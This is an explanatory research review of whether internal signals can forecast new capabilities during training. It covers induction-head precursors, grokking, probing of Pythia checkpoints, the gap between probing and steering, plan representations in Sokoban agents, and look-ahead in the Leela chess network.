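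Suppose the alarm goes off on day 50 of a training run. The capability should arrive around day 60, with a range of about day 55 to day 68. The developer has roughly ten days' notice, but should be ready in five. If the alarm went off on day 5, she would have about one day's notice.

One would expect a ratio if a lower learning rate merely slows the whole process down, because every milestone then comes later by the same factor. This does not explain why the ratio is 0.843. Howe hypothesizes that other things the model could learn compete with induction for the same updates.

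He found the ratio after the fact, so he fixed the range at 1.11 to 1.36 and tested it with a new learning rate. All five events fell inside it, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm's date, and new negative runs set off no alarms. Five runs are few, and the range was wide, spanning essentially everything seen in the previous 80. The result would be more convincing if the rule had also held for a different architecture or capability.

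| Test | Forecasting rule | Events inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs held back from the original 30 | Fixed offset | 15 of 15 |
| First new configuration, blind | Fixed offset | 10 of 10 |
| Second new configuration, blind | Fixed offset | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, blind | Ratio | 5 of 5 |

### Public checkpoints

Howe checked the order of events in three families of public language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and found that the precursor came first in all three. His predictions for Pythia were wrong in two respects, however. The precursor appeared earlier than he had expected, and the loss was a better signal. The smallest Pythia model he discusses, with 70 million parameters, later lost the ability to continue repeated text.

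Public checkpoints are too far apart to test the ratio. The Pythia developers saved their models at step 512, at step 1,000, and every 1,000 steps after that. If induction arrives at step 1,000, the ratio puts the alarm near step 840, where there is no checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) has the same problem, with ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia and OLMoE, induction heads and a large group of previous-token heads appeared at the same checkpoint. In OLMo, three induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens of training, but the previous-token group reached Xu's threshold of 30 heads only at 117 billion. That does not refute Howe, because the mechanism needs only one previous-token head.

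Xu also tested a signal that does not require knowing the mechanism, which measures how many different directions a head's output takes across a set of inputs. In the head that became Pythia-1B's strongest induction head, this measure jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, and the head began to attend to the right token between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. Across all three models, the signal rose one or two checkpoints before this change in attention in each of the ten final induction heads that Xu sampled.

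The measure would not be a good warning by itself, though. It also rises in heads that end up attending to the first token of the text regardless of what that token is, and most heads in the finished models are of this kind. An observer could therefore tell that a head was specialising but not what it would do. Following one promising head would not be enough either. The heads that first performed induction and those that performed it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third, so a monitor has to search all the heads at every checkpoint.

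Baherwani and colleagues provide causal evidence from the public Pythia models. For each run, they took the first checkpoint that could do a task and the one just before it. They then imposed the later model's attention patterns on up to 16 heads of the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged, and the earlier model could do the task. For repeated sequences, it needed both a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern.

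Both patterns appeared between the same two checkpoints, but a previous-token head could still have formed earlier. Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads whose replacement made the most difference, and replacing a pattern that was already in place would make no difference, so their method would overlook such a head. Their result therefore leaves open whether the precursor gives lead time in real models. The small Pythia models that never learned the task would be a better test, since they are negative runs that did not have to be constructed.

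### What went wrong in the grokking runs

Howe had begun with grokking, and most of his attempts to forecast it failed. He used 466 runs and set a 5% limit on false alarms. No forecaster stayed within that limit on the arithmetic tasks, because some runs he had designed to fail gave stronger signals than runs that went on to generalise.

In a companion paper, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 97, with a second training objective that pulled together the internal representations of examples in the same group. The network generalised in 22 of 30 runs when the examples in a group had the same sum, in 14 of 15 when they had the same difference, and in none of 20 when the groups were random. Grouping by difference is wrong for this task, but it uses the same kind of internal features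 as grouping by sum.

In these experiments, representations of examples with the same answer began to cluster during the plateau, before accuracy jumped. As with the commutator defect, even a signal that precedes every jump is of little use as a warning if it is just as strong in runs where accuracy never jumps.

The thresholds Howe fitted in one domain did not work in another, which is consistent with the spectral entropy results in the previous section. He also found a trade-off between keeping false alarms low and coping with a changed training recipe, so a developer would have to retest each monitor after any substantial change. He had fitted one false-alarm limit to a single negative run, which made the threshold meaningless, so he later required a minimum number of negative runs.

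The most instructive failure was a probe that needed no labelled examples, and so might have worked for a capability that has never appeared. In a confirmation test, Howe found that it had been detecting his interventions rather than signs that generalisation was approaching. This can happen whenever researchers alter the training to produce runs that fail. The alteration leaves its own traces in the network, and a detector can use them to tell failed runs from successful ones without picking up anything about the capability. Failed runs are needed to measure false alarms, but they have to match the successful runs in everything except whether the capability develops.

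### How far the result reaches

The four questions have unusually clear answers for induction in small transformers. The signal came before the capability, by about a sixth of the time the capability took to appear. The combined alarm gave no false positives in 33 negative runs. The network needs the previous-token head to copy. Howe did all of this on one consumer graphics card, so others can check it cheaply.

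Howe acknowledges that little of it would transfer to the largest models. His own models had two layers and learned artificial languages, and the public ones had at most about a billion parameters. A frontier developer trains one large model at a time, without a set of identical runs for working out the ratio or blocked runs for counting false alarms. Howe thinks developers could in principle build blocked runs at any scale, and that a library of them is the most useful thing they could take from his work. Finding a precursor is harder. Howe knew what to look for because other researchers had worked out how induction heads operate years before, and no one has yet identified a precursor for most of the capabilities that worry people.

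## Pythia checkpoints: a variable readable from the start and hardly used

A developer who does not know the mechanism behind a capability could still train a probe for a variable the capability needs and watch for the checkpoint at which the variable becomes decodable. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun tried this across the Pythia models and concluded that probes make good early-warning sensors, although they decoded the variables equally early in models that learned the tasks and in models that did not.

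### Three measures

Xun used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints of each, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four families of tasks all had one-token answers. One tested a plain contrast between answers, one added distracting cues, one set the right answer against the model's prior, and one measured interference from related but wrong material.

The first of the study's three measures is how well a linear probe reads the target variable, expressed as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example in which the variable is present than to a random example in which it is absent, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

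The second measure needs no probe. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and Xun computed:

answer score = logit of the designated answer − highest logit of any other token

The answer score is the answer's value minus that of the highest alternative, so values of 4.1 and 3.6 give a score of 0.5. The AUROC of this score measures how well the model's own output separates right answers from wrong ones.

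For the third measure, a causal test, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations and recorded the average change in the answer score. Adding any vector disturbs a network somewhat, so Xun compared each result with the effects of adding random vectors of the same length. An effect counted as detectable if it was at least two standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors.

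The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The output was much slower, as the four models with a full published series show:

| Training step | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 16,000 | 0.583 | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.662 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.815 |
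| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

Xun's results from four models are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that information reaches the output later in larger models. The 12B model fits that conclusion, since it trailed the 2.8B and 6.9B models from step 16,000 to step 64,000 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. But the 2.8B model also passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, the 6.9B model was ahead of the 2.8B model over the same steps, and the 1B model stayed low throughout.

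The causal test detected no effect in 43 of the 48 model-checkpoint combinations. In four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, a push towards the answer lowered the answer's score. The only positive effect, in the 12B model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the band by chance, so Xun is right to draw no conclusion about timing from the positive effect.

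According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal. But no lasting causal effect had appeared in any model by the end of training, so the data don't show an end to the lag.

Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Both hypotheses assumed that control through the probe's direction has a single onset. One predicted that this onset shifts with model size, and the other that it consolidates over training. Both verdicts were indeterminate. The estimated slope against size was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87. On the training axis, three of the six models met the criterion, one of them by about six trillionths. Xun argues that looking for a single onset was the mistake, because the three measures develop at different speeds. That explanation may be right, but the registered tests do not confirm it. A replication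 on OLMo-2 found the same pattern at smaller magnitude, but it covered only two model sizes, and the study's rules capped the verdict at "weak" for fewer than three.

### A signal that is always on

Xun writes that the data support internal readability, and hence monitoring with probes, "strongly and unconditionally". Suppose a developer takes this as advice about forecasting. She raises an alarm when the probe's AUROC reaches 0.99 and defines the event as the output's AUROC passing 0.9. The alarm goes off at step 1,000 in all four models in the table. In the 2.8B and 12B models the event follows somewhere between steps 64,000 and 143,000, which is a lead of at least 63,000 steps. In the 1B and 6.9B models it never comes, so half the alarms are false. (The 6.9B model finished at 0.896, and a slightly lower threshold would count it as a success. The 1B model would still be a false alarm.)

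A rule that ignored the network and predicted at step 1,000 that every model would learn the tasks would have the same record. Howe's forecasts worked because the precursor formed later in runs where the capability came later, but here the alarm always comes at the same step.

The data do support the weaker claim that a probe which reads a variable reliably at step 1,000 can detect what a particular prompt has put into the activations. This is useful for monitoring single outputs.

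Looking more closely at a probe does not necessarily recover a forecast. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from step 0 to step 36,000, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A probe that separated sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" was right 59% of the time at step 0, 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, after which its accuracy hardly moved. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much the probe could tolerate before its accuracy fell below 60%. The tolerated noise fell from about 18 at step 4,000 to about 5 at step 36,000, but most of this change came from the changing scale of the activations. After correction for scale, the tolerated noise was nearly constant.

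A harder test worked better. It used a second set of sentences in which the moral difference depended on context, such as lying to "protect" someone versus lying to "humiliate" them. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. Accuracy rose from 55% at the start to 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000. That is still early in training, but a signal that rises over thousands of steps could at least differ between runs.

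The same study gives a reason to distrust probes that succeed very early in training. Across four sets of sentences, the more accurately a simple word-based classifier could separate the sentences without any network, the earlier the probes began to work. Probes crossed the threshold at step 1,000 on the easiest set and at step 6,000 on the hardest.

### What the standard checks rule out

A near-perfect probe at step 1,000 may mean that the model has learned something, that the probe itself learned it, or that the answer was obvious from the prompt.

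Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with random labels, known as a control task, which addresses the first worry. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising the labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is weak evidence about the network underneath. A large gap between the two scores rules out memorisation by the probe, but it does not show that the network computed anything, because the word's identity may be enough to give the answer.

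To check whether a probe finds more than the input text already reveals, researchers train a classifier on the raw input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* (2026) applies this test strictly, counting a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a classifier trained on the prompt's text. Many probes would look much weaker under this rule. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier using only word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B. Other probes beat the text classifiers comfortably. Those in *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicted which capabilities a query calls for, and on queries with deliberately misleading wording they were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

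A probe on an untrained network is a further baseline. It shows how much the architecture makes readable before any learning, since random layers still mix the words of a sentence together and preserve much of what was in them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared sentiment probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. The probes on every trained layer did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. In Pythia-160M, a probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variation using only the model's initial representations of the words. The trained layers improved on this only slightly.

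Xun reports none of these baselines. This is a serious gap because the main result is a probe that already works at the first checkpoint examined. An untrained baseline would be easy to add, since Pythia's developers also released the models at step 0. If the probe reached 0.99 there too, its success at step 1,000 would be due to the prompts and the architecture, and even finding the signal before the behaviour would not be evidence about training.

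The last check is to remove the variable and see whether the model gets worse. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained a probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut the model's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so much of the damage came from losing the information itself. Probes could also identify where phrases begin and end with 83% to 85% accuracy, but removing that information didn't lower word-prediction accuracy when the model could see the word it was predicting, and lowered it by about one percentage point when the word was hidden. A variable whose removal does no harm may still matter in an earlier layer, but these results show that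 a high probe score doesn't prove that the model uses the variable.

### Reading and steering

Xun tested adding the probe's direction to the activations but not removing it. Stronger additions did no better, which counts against the objection that the intervention was too weak. Xun also argues that adding the probe's own direction is the most direct intervention available, so anyone who expects early control must explain why a more elaborate method would succeed where this one failed. Using the same strength throughout keeps models and checkpoints comparable. The conclusion applies only to steering a finished model through its activations, not to editing its weights.

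The flat response to stronger pushes is the best part of this reply, but the point about comparability is less convincing. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end. The measurements were also noisy. The largest average effect of such a push in the study was 0.016, while random pushes in the two largest models typically moved the answer score by about 0.03. The study could therefore have missed an effect in those two models as large as any seen in the smaller ones.

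The claim that the probe's direction is the most direct way to change the variable has held up worst. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is the variable plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise. But pushing the activation along the probe's direction also lowers the second number, which doesn't depend on the variable. A better push changes only the first number, along the direction in which the two classes' averages differ.

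In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between the best probe and the difference of averages in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They held the side effects on unrelated text constant, so no direction could appear to steer better simply by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, but directions in between steered better than either.

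Other models show a wider gap. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) could tell from Gemma 2-2B's activations whether a question concerned an invented place or person, with an AUROC of 1.000. But the direction they used for detection lay about 83 degrees from the one that made the model decline to answer. However, a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that tracked whether a gain or loss was still on paper or already settled. Pushing the activations either way along it left the median bet unchanged. The same kind of push also barely changed the model's answer when they asked it directly whether the gain or loss was settled, which makes the result less decisive.

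This evidence changes what Xun's null result means. By the last checkpoint, the 2.8B model's output separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.968, so information about the variable was clearly reaching the output by some route. It is much safer to conclude that intervening along the probe's direction has little effect on the output than that the variable is "increasingly ignored by the readout", as Xun describes it.

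Xun also anticipates the objection that the tasks were too narrow, and answers that simple, controlled contrasts make the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task comparable. Xun leaves open-ended writing and longer interactions for later work. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but none of the tasks requires a chain of dependent steps, so the results bear on long-horizon capabilities only by analogy.

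Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that a model's output is sensitive to only a few dozen of the thousands of directions in its activations, and that these vary with the context. They trained probes restricted to directions that had a large effect on average. Steering with these probes worked 17% to 118% better than with ordinary ones, depending on the model, while detection was only about 3% worse. Running them over Pythia's checkpoints, starting at step 0, would be a fairer test of whether a variable becomes readable before the model uses it.

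## Sokoban: plans that formed together with planning behaviour

Xun's probes on Pythia read a variable that the models hardly seemed to use. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found a network whose activations contain a plan, and they can redirect the network by changing that plan. They also tracked both the plan and a behavioural sign of planning through training, so Sokoban tests early warning for planning more directly than anything above.

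### A game that punishes short-sighted moves

A Sokoban player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can ruin a level long before it ends. Suppose a dead-end corridor has a target at its mouth with a box beside it, and a second box and target at its far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward at once but seals the corridor and makes the level impossible to finish. The player has to move the near box out of the way first.

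Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reinforcement learning to train networks to play Sokoban. They gave the agent no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves, and no search procedure. The network's layers keep a separate set of activations for each square of the board and carry them over from one move to the next. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs through them three times, called ticks, before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

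Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and one of their criteria was that a planner should make good use of extra time to think. They made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which let the network keep computing while the board stayed the same. The agents then solved about 5% more levels from a medium-difficulty set, which contained levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing. An agent that had only memorised a response to each position should not improve by waiting, so the gain suggests planning, but it does not show what the network computes during the extra steps.

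### A plan in the form of a map

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of an agent of this design. They had trained it for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it might plan square by square, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends mostly on its neighbours. They therefore trained linear probes to read two variables for each square: the direction from which the agent will next enter it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never.

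If the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then one square down, the box variable is "right" on the box's current square and the next one, and "down" on the square after that. It is "never" on any square that no box will leave again. Together, these values show the box's route.

Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each value separately, using

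F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and averaged the five scores. P is the share of the probe's answers of "up", for example, that are correct, and R is the share of the true cases of "up" that the probe finds. A probe that read the 32 activations for one square in the second layer scored 0.93 on box pushes. A probe that saw only what was on that square of the raw board scored 0.25. When they let both probes see the eight surrounding squares too, the raw-board probe rose to 0.52 and the other only to 0.95. Most of the information about a square's future was therefore already stored at that square. A linear probe on the raw board is a fairly weak opponent, since nobody could work out a route by adding up the contents of nine squares, but this is still a check that Xun's study lacked.

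Bush and colleagues also tested the more obvious idea that the agent stores a list of coming moves. They trained probes to predict its action one to ten moves ahead. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the earlier ones, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. A developer who had tested only for a list of moves might have concluded that the agent did not plan.

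The map also improves with thinking time. When the agent was forced to stand still for five steps, the network got 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the ticks went on. Bush and colleagues also built 80 levels of the corridor puzzle for each of four corridor lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them. It needed none for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, a path grew backwards from the far end. Once the path reached the mouth, the agent dropped its plan to push the near box in. A general benefit from waiting could have many causes, but it is hard to see why longer corridors should take more thinking steps unless the network was extending a path along them.

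### Changing the plan

To test causation, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for a suitable move to those at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

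| Route changed | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions did better than one might expect, and their results varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every row. Bush and colleagues then used 200 levels similar to the corridor puzzle, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. Adding part of the right plan to its activations let it solve many of them immediately, so the intervention could substitute for thinking time.

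All 200 levels of each type came from rotating and reflecting 25 handmade designs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, objected that such levels are too simple and ran a similar test on hard levels with an agent they had trained themselves. Changing the plan for a box changed the direction of its next push 49% of the time, or 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the plan for the agent's own path worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous count. The network clearly uses the box plan, but the earlier near-perfect results for the agent's path may be due in large part to the easy levels.

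### Whether the plan came first

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million training steps, a fifth of the full run. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and recorded their scores. They also gave the agent five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels and counted how many more it solved than it did without them. The probe scores in all three layers rose together with the benefit from thinking.

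A second internal measure was the improvement in the decoded plan between the first and the fifteenth extra tick. This improvement also appeared early in training and was larger at checkpoints where the agent gained more from thinking.

Neither result shows that an internal measure moved first. Bush and colleagues plotted the internal measures against the behavioural one, with a dot for each checkpoint. They did not report when either began to change, a lead time or a correlation coefficient. They write that the agent benefits reliably from thinking time only once its representations are "sufficiently formed", as one would expect if the representations came first. But they conclude that the representations and the behaviour coincide, and on the published evidence the probe tracks current planning behaviour rather than forecasting it. Plotting both measures against training time could easily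 test for a lead of a few million steps.

The probe score could also hide a lead or create a false one, because it depends partly on how predictable the agent is. Early in training, the agent pushes boxes more or less at random, so even a perfect probe could not predict its moves. Once it starts pushing boxes towards targets, its moves become easier to predict, and the score can rise even if the network represents them no better than before. Running the raw-board probe at every checkpoint would show how much of the rise came from the agent becoming more predictable.

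An ordinary test might have given warning just as early. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, a network of the same design solved 80% of ordinary levels after only 20 million steps. If Bush and colleagues' agent learned at a similar pace, its success rate would have shown well before the last of the 50 checkpoints that it was becoming good at Sokoban.

### Thinking time as a test of planning

A forecast also needs a well-defined event, and the benefit from thinking time is hard to define as one. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked their agent over two billion training steps. Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, and it kept growing slightly until about 200 million. After that, it held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones, even though the agent's success rate on medium levels rose from 48% at 100 million steps to 77% at the end.

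They suspect that the agent had become better at deciding when to think. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a small penalty. During these circles, the decoded plan's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at comparable moments elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of its early circles disappeared. An agent that already takes the time it needs will gain less from extra time, so a shrinking benefit from extra time does not mean that the agent plans less.

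Other designs showed the internal signal of planning with little or no behavioural signal. Bush and colleagues trained an agent with one layer and nine ticks, which solved 85% of unseen levels. Thinking time added only 0.8% on medium levels, yet their probes could read both variables and their interventions changed the agent's route. They also found plans in a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory between moves, which cannot benefit from thinking time because it starts afresh at every step. Interventions worked well at its first block, even though probes were more accurate at later blocks.

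The network without memory counts as a false alarm if the event being predicted is a benefit from thinking time. If the event is planning, the alarm was right and the behavioural test missed the planning. None of these studies reports probes on an agent that failed to learn to plan, so they give no false-alarm rate under either definition. Guez and colleagues' simpler recurrent network, which gained nothing from extra thinking time, would be an obvious candidate for a negative run, but the same probes would not fit it because its activations do not form a map of the board.

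### Labels from the agent's own future

A more basic obstacle to using these probes as a warning is that their labels describe what one agent does at one stage of its training. To label a square, a researcher has to watch the agent play to the end of the level and see whether it entered the square or pushed a box off it. Bush and colleagues therefore had to collect new labels and train new probes at every checkpoint.

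This kind of probe can confirm that an agent that behaves as if it plans really has a plan. But it is hard to build one for a plan the agent has not yet begun to carry out. A researcher could train a probe on an agent early in its training, though the labels would mostly record aimless moves.

Applying the finished agent's probe to earlier checkpoints requires the same hindsight as using the key frequencies in grokking. The labels could instead come from outside the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal solutions to the levels with A*, a standard search algorithm. One could train a probe on those solutions to look for a good route in the activations of an agent that does not yet follow one. This probe would miss workable plans that are not optimal, and training it requires a program that already solves the task.

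### Reading the plan from the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, offer a more promising lead. They re-examined the 2024 agent, in which each layer keeps 32 activations, called channels, for every square. Of the 96 channels in total, 59 hold parts of the plan directly. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the agent's success rate by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 11%. The larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the success rate by 41%.

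Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than changing activations along a probe's direction. The gain was small for boxes (86% against 83%) but large for the agent's own path (53% against 21%). Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between reading and steering in language models.

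Knowing the channels made it possible to see in the weights how the agent builds its plan:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets as the beginnings of paths.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each path by copying its activation to the next square in the direction of movement. Other kernels add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles contribute negative values. These spread back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another route grow.
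4. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In 2024 they had found no sign of two plans present at once and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search among alternatives. The newer result weakens that conclusion, although the route that stays active is often just the one that connects first.

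The kernels are possible precursors because a network might well form them before it can chain them into a plan long enough to solve a level. A kernel that moves an activation one square in the direction of travel is a recognisable part of the mechanism, so a researcher can look for it in the weights without watching the agent play. Taufeeque and colleagues found such kernels in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

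Their paper analyses finished networks, though, so it does not show when the kernels formed. They knew where to look only because they had already matched channels to the agent's later moves. Anyone monitoring for these kernels would have to search every pair of channels at each checkpoint, and would need to know how often the same pattern appears in networks that never plan. Copying an activation to a neighbouring square could easily serve a simpler purpose, such as tracking where the agent has just moved.

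## Chess: look-ahead that does not always decide the move

In Sokoban, internal plans and planning behaviour developed over the same stretch of training. In chess, however, researchers have found a network that often represents a winning sequence of moves internally but still plays a different move.

### One move from one pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. The search explores possible continuations, and part of the network, called the policy network, suggests which moves to explore. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search. It processes the board in a single pass through 15 layers and gives every legal move a probability. It cannot try a move and see what happens, so any look-ahead has to take place within those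 layers. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela policy network, also without search, reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs.

The network learned to match the results of searches run with an earlier Leela network. This training favors looking ahead, because the network does better if it can reproduce in one pass some of what those searches found by exploring possible moves.

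The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. The network scores a move using only the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on, so those squares are a good guess for where to find information about the move. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that some internal features of a related chess network made little sense from the positions that activated them most, but became clear once researchers saw which squares they were active on.

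### The squares of future moves

Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores future moves on the squares where the pieces will land. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 and delivers mate. If Leela looks ahead to the rook move, the activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500. In each puzzle they kept, Leela gave each correct move a probability of at least 50%, a much weaker network gave each no more than 10%, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

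For the causal test, the researchers changed each board slightly, for instance by adding a pawn, so that the right move no longer worked. They chose changes that barely affected the weaker network's output, because simple rules of thumb would probably not detect them either. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

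Replacing the activations on the follow-up move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most important unrelated square in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, the current move's landing square had the largest effect, which is consistent with information about the follow-up having moved there.

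One attention head, L12H12, carries some of that information. In more than 10% of the puzzles, zeroing the single number that links the two landing squares in this head cut the log-odds by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect. Other heads attend along the paths of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the follow-up square, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. These heads seem to compute what the piece could do once it reaches that square.

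Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe with the same structure as an attention head. It gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t) + c

Here h_t is the list of activations on the current move's landing square, h_y is the list on square y, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the number c. The probe predicts that the follow-up move will land on the square with the highest score. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The paper describes this as predicting the best move two turns ahead, though its plot gives the 92% for the landing square alone.

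### Strong dependence on the position

These results come from an unusual set of positions. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the current move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the one that links the landing squares.

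*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the current move landed and the follow-up move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. L12H12 was also more important in positions that led to checkmate, while head L12H17 was more active in the other positions. A monitor that tracked only one head would therefore miss look-ahead in many positions.

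Cruz found information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' turns and starting with the current one, so the furthest is Leela's fourth move. The landing square of Leela's third move had a measurable causal effect in most groups of puzzles. A probe for the fourth move had low accuracy, but did better than on a random network.

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play. Cruz used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good lines. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, so both lines seem to influence the choice. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This distinction matters for forecasting because learned patterns might fail in unfamiliar positions where a general procedure would still work.

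### Forgotten puzzles

While Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles that Leela solved, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at ones it got wrong. They used the logit lens, which switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and turns what remains into move probabilities. Play got stronger as more layers were kept, and the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 1670 at the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

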